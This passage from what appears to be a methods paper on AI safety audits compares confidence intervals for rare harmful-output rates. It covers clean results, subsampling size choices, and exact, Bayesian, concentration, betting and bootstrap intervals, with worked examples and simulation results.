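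$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n\approx e^{-n(p_u-p_s)}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the audit. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by only about 23%. If none of 10,000 outputs is harmful, the same odds fall by a factor of about 150, but the odds of a 0.001% rate against a 0.0005% rate fall by only about 5%.

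Kaur calculates how many independent outputs a clean audit needs when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| What the clean result achieves | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

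The required reduction in the odds depends on the prior odds and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If both rates seem equally likely beforehand, and deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the auditors need the hundredfold reduction. Kaur concludes that existing public test sets, with at most 2,100 prompts among those reviewed, can support useful claims about rates near 1% but are far too small for rare, catastrophic failures. If an audit can test at most 100,000 outputs, a clean result can't halve the odds of the elevated rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%.

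The paper also reports that, at a 1% elevated rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favor the acceptable rate, because even one failure is fewer than the roughly 2.6 expected at that rate or the roughly five expected at the elevated rate. At much lower rates, a single failure favors the elevated rate and carries more evidence than a clean result.

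Besides running more prompts, auditors can make a clean result informative by using a test that unsafe models fail much more often than acceptable ones. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-team campaign that finds a harmful output 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at an elevated rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. The campaign counts as one trial even if it involves a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

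A report of zero events should therefore state the denominator and what it counts, such as tasks or attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 attempts each. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts ranges from five to 30, depending on difficulty. These results count different things, so auditors can't treat them as equivalent in a formula for independent trials. A figure of 0% published without a denominator may not mean zero events, because the developer may have rounded it.

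*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections among 20 independent components in a control test of an AI evaluation system. It gives the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-detection rate, 13.9%, rather than claiming that the system makes no such errors, and compares that limit with a tolerance of 20% set in advance. A finer count gives zero in 54 and an upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as descriptive only and limits its claim to the kinds of component it tested.

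Even a correct upper limit applies only to the process that produced the audited outputs. Kaur notes that a clean result on test prompts places no limit on the rate in deployment unless something links those prompts to deployment inputs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents. It derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts, and warns that these limits can change substantially with the modeling assumptions.

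## Choosing the subsample size

Auditors who use subsampling have to choose b, the number of outputs in each subset. With few events this choice can change the interval a great deal. To see why, let f = b/n be the share of the audit in each subset. The endpoints from the earlier formula are then

$$\text{lower}=\frac1n\left[S(1+\sqrt f)-\frac{K_{\text{high}}}{\sqrt f}\right],\qquad \text{upper}=\frac1n\left[S(1+\sqrt f)-\frac{K_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt f}\right],$$

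where K_low and K_high are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the number of events in a subset. Most of the instability comes from these quantiles, because they must be whole numbers.

### Five events in 10,000 outputs

The hypergeometric distribution gives these 95% intervals for the audit with five harmful outputs among 10,000:

| b | Average events per subset | Subsets with no events | K_low | K_high | Lower limit | Upper limit |
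|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.055% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 77% | 0 | 1 | 0.016% | 0.061% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 59% | 0 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.066% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 3 | 0.005% | 0.072% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 3% | 0 | 5 | 0.015% | 0.085% |

K_low is zero in every row, so the upper limit equals its cap of (1 + √f) times the observed rate and rises steadily with f. The highest upper limit for any b is about 0.086%, reached when b is around 5,200. Just above that size, K_low becomes 1 and the limit drops to about 0.072%. Both values are below the exact upper limit of 0.117%.

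The lower limit rises and falls as b increases. At b = 100, the formula gives −0.045%, which auditors would report as zero. At b = 500, K_high is still 1, but one event in 500 outputs is a lower rate than one in 100, so the lower limit rises to 0.016%. At about b = 528, K_high changes from 1 to 2, so the lower limit falls from 0.018% at b = 520 to zero at b = 540, although the data are the same. It then climbs again until K_high reaches 3, and the pattern repeats.

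When b is 50 or less, fewer than 2.5% of the subsets contain an event, so both quantiles are zero and the interval's two endpoints are equal. At b = 50, the interval is the single point 0.054%, which is above the observed rate of 0.05%.

### 400 events in 40,000 outputs

The next table uses the same values of f for the audit with 400 events. The last column applies the finite population correction, which accounts for the overlap between the subsets and the full sample.

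| b | Average events per subset | K_low | K_high | 95% interval | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.900% to 1.075% | 0.899% to 1.075% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 29 | 0.899% to 1.089% | 0.897% to 1.092% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 29 | 52 | 0.905% to 1.087% | 0.900% to 1.092% |
| 8,000 | 80 | 65 | 96 | 0.911% to 1.084% | 0.900% to 1.094% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 181 | 219 | 0.933% to 1.067% | 0.905% to 1.095% |

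Without the correction, the upper limits differ by about 2% of the observed rate in the audit with 400 events and about 61% in the audit with five. The whole-number steps are the same size in both audits when measured in events, but they matter much less when there are 400. At f = 5%, raising a quantile by one moves an endpoint by the equivalent of 4.5 events, which is 89% of the observed rate with five events and 1.1% with 400.

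The uncorrected interval narrows at b = 20,000 because each subset contains half of the audit. For a normally distributed estimate, the interval's coverage would be only about 83%. The correction largely removes this narrowing, and the upper limits for b between 2,000 and 20,000 then agree to within 0.004 percentage points. With five events, the correction makes the upper limits disagree more, and they range from 0.055% at b = 100 to 0.100% at b = 5,000.

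In simulations of a related method, *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025) found that coverage seemed to depend on subsample size with 250 observations, but found no systematic effect in large samples.

### What the theory allows

Politis and colleagues prove that subsampling is valid simultaneously over a range of subsample sizes b. The usual conditions on b must hold at both ends of the range, and the largest size must be small enough for Hoeffding's bound to cover all the sizes together. Auditors may choose b from the data as long as the probability that it falls within such a range approaches one.

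These conditions leave a lot of freedom in any one audit, since √n, n^(2/3) and n^(3/4) all meet them. For 10,000 outputs, these subsample sizes are 100, 464 and 1,000, and with five events they give lower limits of 0%, 0.014% and 0.003%. Calculations of the best order for b don't determine its size, because they leave out the constant. Politis and colleagues note that this constant typically depends on the unknown distribution of the data and that estimating it may work poorly in samples of realistic size.

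The best subsample size, as a power of n, depends on the estimator. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, simulated nominal 95% intervals for four estimators, with 10,000 data sets for each setting. A subsample size of n^(1/3) worked reasonably well for the shorth (the mean of the values in the shortest interval containing half the data) but poorly for a rank correlation.

### Minimum volatility

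Several rules choose b from the data. The minimum volatility rule assumes that there is a range of b in which the interval hardly changes, and it looks for that range. In the version by Politis and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Compute the interval for every b between a smallest and a largest candidate.
2. For each b, take the lower endpoints at b and at the k sizes on either side of it, where k is 2 or 3, and compute their standard deviation.
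3. Do the same for the upper endpoints and add the two standard deviations.
4. Use the b with the smallest sum.

They tested the rule on the mean of a time series with 250 observations, using 1,000 simulated series per setting and candidate subsample sizes from 4 to 40. When the noise was normal and the correlation between successive values was 0.5, nominal 95% intervals covered the mean 87% to 90% of the time with fixed sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and 92% with the rule. When the correlation was 0.95, coverage was 41% to 73% with the fixed sizes and 74% with the rule. The rule did about as well as the best fixed size, which an analyst would not know, but its coverage was still far below 95% when the sample was too small for the dependence in it.

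Dalitz and Lögler got much worse results with independent data. Coverage never approached 95% for any of their four estimators, and for the shorth it was only about 70% even in large samples. The rule always selected a size proportional to n, which violates the condition that b/n shrink to zero. Dalitz and Lögler allowed subsample sizes up to half the sample, whereas Politis and colleagues stopped at 16%.

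In a rare-event audit, the rule can select a b at which the interval looks stable only because the subsamples contain little information. Suppose the auditors with five events try every b from 4 to 500, with k = 2, and replace negative lower limits with zero. For b between 51 and 291, the lower limit is always zero and the upper limit rises only from 0.054% to 0.059%. The rule therefore selects b = 289, where 86% of the subsets contain no events. If they extend the search to 5,000, it selects b = 1,778, where the lower limit is again stuck at zero and the upper limit is 0.071%.

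### Calibration by simulation

Auditors can also estimate the coverage at each candidate b. They treat the observed rate as the true one, simulate many audits at that rate, and compute a subsampling interval from each. They then choose the b whose simulated coverage is closest to 95%. The software manual *estimate.m* describes such a search, which tries only 15 sizes, by default between n^0.3 and n^0.9, because trying every size would take too long.

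For 10,000 outputs, those sizes run from about 16 to 3,981. If the true rate produces five events on average, none of them gives more than 73% coverage, and no b of any size can give more than about 87%. Calibration therefore can't find a good b here, but it would show the auditors that there isn't one if they check the simulated coverage as well as which b scored best.

Calibration is less reliable for estimators that are harder to simulate. Dalitz and Lögler tried a version that estimates coverage by resampling the data twice. The estimated coverage was usually either far too low or almost 100%, and the computation ran too slowly for them to evaluate the method fully.

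### Comparing successive sizes

*On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008) studies a rule that compares whole distributions instead of endpoints. The analyst starts with the full sample size and repeatedly multiplies it by a factor q, often 0.75. At each size, they compute the distribution of the rescaled differences and measure the largest gap between its cumulative probabilities and those at the next smaller size. The rule selects the size where this gap is smallest. If several sizes tie, the version in *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (Shao and Politis, 2012) uses the largest.

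This was the best of the rules Dalitz and Lögler evaluated. Coverage approached 95% for all four estimators as samples grew, although the selected size varied considerably between data sets. For a mean, the closest of the four to an event rate, the ordinary bootstrap still had better coverage. It lost this advantage only in samples of about 2,000 or more, and only if the analyst happened to pick a good subsample size.

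Rakhsha and colleagues used a similar rule in their method for selecting answers from language models. The rule performed about as well as setting the subsample size to the square root of the number of answers, and both were close to the best possible choice. But their method only needed to identify the most probable answer, which is easier than estimating a 2.5% quantile.

With five events in 10,000 outputs, the rule avoids small subsets. When almost all subsets contain no events, the subsampling distribution has nearly all its probability at a single point, −√b·S/n. That point shifts as b changes, so the gap between distributions is large even for neighboring sizes, such as 0.93 for b = 134 and b = 101. The smallest gap, 0.19, is between b = 4,219 and b = 3,165, so the rule selects 4,219. Each subset then contains 42% of the audit's outputs, and the interval runs from 0.021% to 0.082%.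 Its upper limit is still well below that of the exact interval.

None of the three rules helps choose b when the audit finds no events. The interval is the single point zero for every b, so the volatility and the gaps between distributions are also zero. Simulated audits at a rate of zero contain no events either, so the estimated coverage is 100%. An auditor who looked only at these diagnostics would wrongly conclude that every b was ideal.

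### Adjusting the interval for b

Shao and Politis adjust the confidence level to suit the analyst's chosen b instead of looking for the best b. The usual theory treats f as negligible, but they keep f fixed as the sample grows, so its effect remains in the calculation.

Their method is for time-ordered data, where the subsets are runs of consecutive observations. For any candidate value of the mean, the analyst computes the share of runs whose rescaled deviation is at least as large as the full sample's deviation from that candidate. If the candidate is correct, the usual theory predicts that this share is below 5% in 5% of samples. With f fixed, it falls below 5% more often, so the ordinary interval excludes the true value too often. Shao and Politis simulated the correct cutoffs for f up to 0.2 and fitted curves to them. For a one-sided 95% limit the curve is

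$$\alpha_{\text{adjusted}}=0.05-0.2289f-0.1325f^2.$$

At f = 5% the analyst uses the 3.8% quantile instead of the 5% quantile, and at f = 10% the 2.6% quantile.

The simulations tested symmetric 95% intervals on series of 100 observations, using runs of 3 to 16 observations and 10,000 simulated series per setting. When successive values were positively correlated, the ordinary intervals covered the mean too rarely. The adjusted intervals came closer to 95% coverage in most settings, especially with longer runs, and were only slightly wider. When successive values were negatively correlated, the adjusted intervals tended to cover the mean too often, which is the safer error for an audit.

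The adjustment cannot help when there are only five events. At b = 500, the 3.8% and 5% quantiles of K are both zero, so the upper limit stays at 0.061%. For independent outputs and random subsets, auditors don't need these curves because the finite population correction accounts for the overlap. Shao and Politis also leave open how to choose b.

### The number of random subsets

The number of random subsets, B, is a separate choice from the subsample size, b. A larger B reduces simulation noise but doesn't change the distribution that the auditors are simulating. Politis gives an example with 200,000 observations and b fixed at 500, where an analyst can use about 200, 400 or 800 runs of observations, depending on the available computing time.

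Simulation noise can still matter when a quantile is close to a jump. With five events and b = 500, the correct K_high is 1, because slightly less than 2.5% of the subsets contain two or more events. With 1,000 random subsets, the auditors would have about a one in four chance of getting 2, which would change the lower limit from 0.016% to zero. With 10,000 subsets, the chance would be about one in 20. The upper limit would be 0.061% either way.

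The modified interval in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* suits auditors who can compute only a few subsets. The rescaled differences from 19 subsets divide the number line into 20 gaps, counting the two open-ended ones. If the full sample's error behaves like one more draw from the same continuous distribution, it is equally likely to fall into any gap. The range from the smallest to the largest difference spans 18 of the 20 gaps, which gives 90% coverage. A two-sided 95% interval needs at least 39 subsets.

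The paper tested nominal 90% intervals for the maximum of 100 uniform values, using subsets of about 22 values and 1,000 simulated data sets. The usual interval covered the true maximum too rarely when B was small. The modified interval reached 90% coverage when B was 19 or more, and was slightly wider. A second test, with 1,000 observations of 100 variables each, gave the same result.

The modification corrects for a small B but not for a poorly chosen b. It assumes that the differences from the subsets are distributed much like the error of the full sample, but with five events they are not. Nearly any 39 subsets of 500 outputs will include some with no events, so the upper limit will again be 0.061%. Lam constructs intervals from even a single resample, but these are wide and assume a normal limiting distribution.

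### Fixing b before the audit

An auditor who chooses b after seeing the results can influence the safety claim and still present the method as ordinary subsampling. With five events, the upper limit ranges from 0.054% at b = 50 to 0.086% at b = 5,200. For a service with a billion responses a day, those limits correspond to about 540,000 and 860,000 harmful outputs daily.

Auditors should therefore write down the rule for b and the version of the interval before they see any results. The rule can depend on the data. For example, they could set b to 10% of the outputs, apply the finite population correction, and use subsampling only if the subsets contain at least 30 events on average. The audit with 400 events would meet this condition with 40 per subset, and its interval would be 0.900% to 1.092%. The audit with five events would not, so the plan should also name a fallback method. Subsampling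 can be valid when b is chosen from the data, but not when an auditor tries several rules and keeps the most favorable result.

The audit report should also give the interval at several other values of b, with the average number of events per subset and the share of subsets that have none. With the correction, subsets of 5%, 10% and 20% of the outputs give upper limits of 1.092%, 1.092% and 1.094% for the audit with 400 events, and 0.061%, 0.067% and 0.075% for the audit with five events. The limit for the five-event audit therefore rises by more than a fifth, and a spread that large is a good reason not to rely on the interval. Close agreement is weaker evidence in its favor, because the upper limits for b between 51 and 291 also agree closely, but all of them are about half the exact limit.

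## Comparison with exact, approximate, Bayesian, concentration and bootstrap intervals

When outputs are independent, auditors can choose from many intervals besides the subsampling one. The table shows two-sided intervals with a nominal level of 95% from 14 methods, for the audit with five harmful outputs among 10,000. The figures are in events per 10,000 outputs, so the observed rate is 5. The last column shows whether coverage is at least 95% for every rate and sample size.

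| Method | Five events | No events | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.6 to 9.4 | 0 to 0 | No |
| Wilson | 2.1 to 11.7 | 0 to 3.8 | No |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.8 to 12.1 | 0 to 4.6 | No |
| Exact | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0 to 3.7 | Yes |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.9 to 11.0 | 0 to 2.5 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.2 to 11.7 | 0.03 to 3.7 | No |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 141 | 0 to 136 | Yes |
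| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 21.8 | 0 to 10.2 | Yes |
| Chernoff | 0.5 to 15.8 | 0 to 7.4 | Yes |
| Hoeffding's stronger inequality | 1.1 to 13.7 | 0 to 3.7 | Yes |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | up to 14.3 | up to 7.4 | Yes, even with monitoring |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1 to 10 | 0 to 0 | No |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 2 to 11 | 0 to 3 | No |
| Subsampling, b = 500 | 1.6 to 6.1 | 0 to 0 | No |

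The upper limits range from 6.1 to 141 per 10,000 responses. For a service with a billion responses a day, these limits correspond to 610,000 and 14 million harmful outputs a day. With five events, the exact interval has the lowest upper limit of the six methods with guaranteed coverage.

### Normal, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals

The normal approximation is the textbook interval,

$$\frac Sn\pm z\sqrt{\frac{(S/n)(1-S/n)}{n}},$$

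where z is 1.96 for a 95% level. It requires enough events for the observed rate to be roughly normal. It also uses the observed rate to estimate its own spread, which causes trouble when events are rare. An audit that finds too few events by luck underestimates both the rate and the spread, so its upper limit is too low for two reasons. With one to three events, the lower end is also negative.

The Wilson interval removes the second problem by using a different spread for each candidate rate. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within z√(p(1−p)/n) of p. Solving for p gives

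$$\frac{S+z^2/2\pm z\sqrt{S(1-S/n)+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

In the example, the interval is centered at 6.9 events per 10,000 and extends 4.8 on either side. The center is the rate the auditors would have observed with about two more events and two more harmless outputs. The Agresti-Coull interval adds these imaginary outputs to the data and then applies the normal formula.

Bai and Lam tested several intervals at a true rate of one in a million. They varied the sample size so that the expected count ranged from five to 100, and they simulated 100,000 audits for each setting. Nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage.

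| Expected events | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With five expected events, nearly all of the normal interval's misses are dangerous ones, where the upper limit is below the true rate. This happens whenever the audit finds two or fewer events, which has a probability of 12.5% instead of the intended 2.5%. Subsampling is much worse, because with b/n = 0.05 its coverage at this expected count cannot exceed 56%.

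Auditors can avoid the worst of these problems by planning for enough events. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend a margin of error between 10% and 50% of the rate. For an expected rate of one in 1,000 and a margin of 4 percentage points, the normal formula gives a sample size of three outputs, and the resulting interval has 0.3% coverage. A margin of half the rate requires about 15,000 outputs, or 15 expected events, and gives 93.3% coverage. A margin of three quarters of the rate requires about seven expected events and gives 90.4% coverage.

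### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The limits of the exact interval are quantiles of beta distributions, so the interval is easy to compare with Bayesian intervals. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(S, n−S+1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(S+1, n−S).

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what rates seem plausible before the audit. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after the audit is

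$$\text{Beta}(S+a,\;n-S+b).$$

The middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval. The uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

When events are rare, b hardly matters, because it is like adding at most one harmless output to 10,000. The value of a matters much more. With a uniform prior, the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(6, 9,996), which is almost identical to the exact interval's upper limit, the same quantile of Beta(6, 9,995). The Jeffreys prior adds half an event instead of one, which lowers the upper limit from 11.7 to 11.0 per 10,000.

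The choice of prior has a larger relative effect when there are zero events. The upper limit is 2.5 per 10,000 with the Jeffreys prior and 3.7 per 10,000 with the uniform prior. For a service with a billion responses a day, those limits mean about 250,000 and 370,000 harmful outputs a day. An auditor who uses a Bayesian interval should therefore choose the prior in advance and name it in the report.

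A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right. Its coverage is then 95% on average over rates drawn from that prior, but can be lower at a particular rate. With five expected events, the Jeffreys interval covers the true rate about 93% of the time. With slightly more than 2.5 expected events, coverage drops to about 90%, because an audit that finds no events produces an upper limit below the true rate.

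Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Normal and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval had only 92.5% coverage. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level for Wilson intervals and for Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

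These results are good evidence against the normal interval in small evaluations, but they are little evidence about rare events, because only about one in 100 of the simulated rates would be below 1%. The design also favors the Bayesian interval, whose average coverage must be correct when the true rates come from its own prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions of rates and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval, but that is a weak standard for a safety claim.

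### Why Hoeffding's bound is so loose

Concentration inequalities limit how often an average can stray far from its expected value. Hoeffding's is the best known, and it gives the interval

$$\frac Sn\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The Hoeffding interval requires independent outputs with values between 0 and 1, and its coverage guarantee holds at every sample size. With 10,000 outputs and a 95% level, the margin is 1.36 percentage points, or 136 events, whether the audit finds no events or 5,000.

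The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case. The variance of a value between 0 and 1 can be as high as ¼, as it is for a fair coin. At a rate of 0.05%, the variance of an event label is only about 0.0005, which is 500 times smaller. Hoeffding's margin is therefore about 22 times too wide, since it scales with the square root of the variance. The inequality also bounds the tails less tightly than the normal approximation does, which adds a further factor of 1.4 and makes the margin 31 times that of the normal interval.

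Bennett's inequality uses the true variance, which auditors don't know. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance Vₙ and add a correction for estimating it. With probability at least 1−δ, the true rate is at most

$$\frac Sn+\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With δ = 2.5%, the two added terms in the example are 6.6 and 10.2 events per 10,000, so the upper limit is 21.8. This is far below the 141 from Hoeffding's bound, but the final term is twice the observed rate. That term matters less in larger audits. With 400 events in 40,000 outputs, the upper limit is 1.17%, compared with 1.68% for Hoeffding's bound and 1.10% for the exact interval.

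For event labels, it is better to use the fact that a low rate implies a low variance. Bai and Lam do this with Chernoff's inequality. With L = ln(2/α), the limits on the expected count are

$$S+\frac L2-\sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4}+2SL}\quad\text{and}\quad S+L+\sqrt{L^2+2SL}.$$

With zero events, the upper limit is 2L, or 7.4, twice the exact limit. Bai and Lam derived this interval because its simple formula shows how the width depends on the event count, but do not recommend it for practical use.

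Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a stronger inequality than the one that usually carries his name. For event labels, its upper limit is the rate p above S/n that solves

$$S\ln\frac{S/n}{p}+(n-S)\ln\frac{1-S/n}{1-p}=\ln\frac2\alpha.$$

This gives 13.7 in the example. With zero events, the first term disappears and the solution equals the exact upper limit.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares Hoeffding, exact and betting bounds on 200 simulated samples of 200 labels each, with a true error rate of 10%. The one-sided 95% upper limits averaged 18.7% for Hoeffding's bound, 15.6% for the betting bound and 14.3% for the exact bound. The next part of this section explains betting bounds.

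The gap is much larger for rare events. Zhou and Wang give formulas for the number of error-free outputs needed to show that a rate is below some limit r with error probability δ:

$$\text{Hoeffding: }\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2r^2},\qquad\text{exact: }\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac1{1-r}}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is at most one in 1,000, auditors would need about 1.5 million outputs, all harmless, using Hoeffding's bound, or about 3,000 using the exact bound. Lowering the limit tenfold multiplies the required number by 100 for Hoeffding's bound and by 10 for the exact bound.

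Zhou and Wang also tested how these differences affect a system that can decline to answer. The system had to keep the error rate among its answers below a chosen budget and used 200 labeled examples to decide which inputs to answer. With a 10% base rate of errors and a 10% budget, the exact bound let the system answer 54.5% of inputs on average, the betting bound 49.4% and Hoeffding's bound none. No run with any of these bounds exceeded the budget. When Zhou and Wang used the observed error rate with no margin, the system exceeded a 5% budget in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the base rate. An auditor who treats the observed rate as an upper limit makes the same mistake.

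### Betting and continuous monitoring

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct intervals from imaginary bets. For each candidate rate m, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate is lower than m. After each output, the bettor's money is multiplied by

$$1-\lambda(X-m),$$

where X is 1 for an event and 0 for a harmless output, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.5, each harmless output earns the bettor a little money and each event costs them about half of what they have.

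If the true rate is m, the game is fair, and the bettor's expected money stays at one unit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the bettor ever reaches 40 units is then at most one in 40, or 2.5%. Auditors can therefore exclude m once the bettor has 40 units. In the example, if m is 14.3 per 10,000, the 9,995 harmless outputs multiply the money by about 1,270 and the five events divide it by about 32. The result is 40 units, so the upper limit is 14.3 per 10,000.

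A second bettor, who bets that the rate is higher than m, gives the lower limit. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses such a pair of bets for audits of incorrect labels. The stakes may depend on the labels seen so far, but not on the next one, and they must be small enough that the bettor can never go into debt. For event labels, stakes suited to the planned sample size lower the upper limit in the example to 13.7, the same limit that Hoeffding's stronger inequality gives.

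The exact limit is still lower, so betting has no advantage for a plain rate when the sample size is fixed. Betting is more useful for severity scores between 0 and 1, which have no binomial formula. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their intervals adapt to the variance of the data and are much narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals.

The other advantage is that auditors can check the results after every output. Ordinary intervals don't allow this, because their coverage applies to one sample size chosen in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) warn in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that such intervals may fail when evaluators use the data to decide when to stop.

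Suppose the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, and the auditors stop as soon as the one-sided exact upper limit falls below that value. They can stop after about 3,000 outputs with no events, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,800 with three. The probability that they have stopped with a limit that is too low is 5% by the first of these points and rises to 7.6%, 9.4% and 10.8% by the next three. It continues to rise if they sample further.

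A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least the nominal level. The betting limits form such a sequence. In the one-sided version, auditors exclude a rate when the bettor reaches 20 units. With a stake of 0.5, they could establish a limit of one in 1,000 after about 6,000 harmless outputs, and each event would add about 1,400 to the number required. If there are no events, this is twice the 3,000 outputs needed with a fixed sample size, but the auditors may stop whenever they like.

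The choice of inequality matters here too. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors the violation rate for a single prompt with a version of Hoeffding's bound meant to hold at every sample size. Its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

With five events in 10,000 outputs and δ = 5%, the procedure gives an upper limit of 183 per 10,000. Establishing a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million harmless outputs. The procedure may be practical for a violation rate of 10% or 20%, but not for a rare event.

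Hsu and Shekhar tried to make confidence sequences narrow faster by using older models' results to decide which questions to ask a new model. Simple uniform sampling sometimes did better. The sequences narrowed more slowly when the method's predictions were wrong or when it gave some questions a very small chance of selection. Auditors who focus on prompts that broke earlier models may face the same problems.

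### The bootstrap and its pseudo-count repair

The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the recomputed rates, relies on the audited outputs being representative of all possible outputs. It has no coverage guarantee in small samples.

*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo estimated the rate of driving errors when human reviewers had checked only some of the possible cases. In a simulation with 11 true events on average and 1,000 repetitions, nominal 90% intervals from the normal approximation and a bootstrap had coverage as low as 60%. This happened at the lowest review rate, where reviewers would confirm only about one event on average.

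The study's preferred method used the gamma distribution and had about 97% coverage in that setting, although its intervals were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap's. If reviewers check every case, the gamma interval is the exact interval for a Poisson count, which for five events is also 1.6 to 11.7. The result therefore agrees with Bai and Lam's finding that when there are few events, the interval with reliable coverage is the one built from the distribution of the count.

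In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested a simple repair for the bootstrap in which the analyst adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. Some of the resampled data sets will then contain failures even if the real data contain none.

Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases with true success rates from 50% to 95%, and drew 2,000 bootstrap data sets for each sample. At the highest rates, the normal interval often had coverage below 90% in samples of fewer than 50, and sometimes 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%. A version that adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness still had trouble with small samples and high rates. The repaired bootstrap, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and exact intervals all reached about 95%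 coverage or more in every setting shown.

A success rate of 95% is a failure rate of 5%, so the expected number of failures in these samples ranges from 0.5 to 12.5. These counts are similar to those in a rare-event audit, even though the rates are much higher. In the audit with five events, the repair changes the bootstrap interval from 1–10 to 2–11 per 10,000. When there are no events, it gives 0–3 per 10,000 instead of a single point. That upper limit is still slightly too low, because 5% of audits would find no events if the true rate were 3 per 10,000.

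Adding one event to the data does not fix the subsampling interval. With b = 500, the upper limit rises only from 6.1 to 7.3, because it still cannot exceed 1.22 times the rate in the data. If the real audit contains no events, adding one gives a limit of 1.2, about a third of the exact limit.

Auditors don't need any version of the bootstrap for a plain rate. Anglin recommends the repair mainly for measures with no simple interval formula, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. In simulations where 10% of texts belonged to the category of interest, the ordinary bootstrap for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage in samples of 30 to 100. The repair, which adds one imaginary case to each of the four possible outcomes, almost always brought coverage to about 95%.

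### Which interval to use for independent outputs

The exact upper limit is the best choice for a safety claim about a plain rate because it guarantees coverage at every rate, gives a sensible answer with zero events and requires no tuning. The concentration bounds also guarantee coverage, but their limits are higher. The normal approximation, the ordinary bootstrap and subsampling give limits that are too low when events are few.

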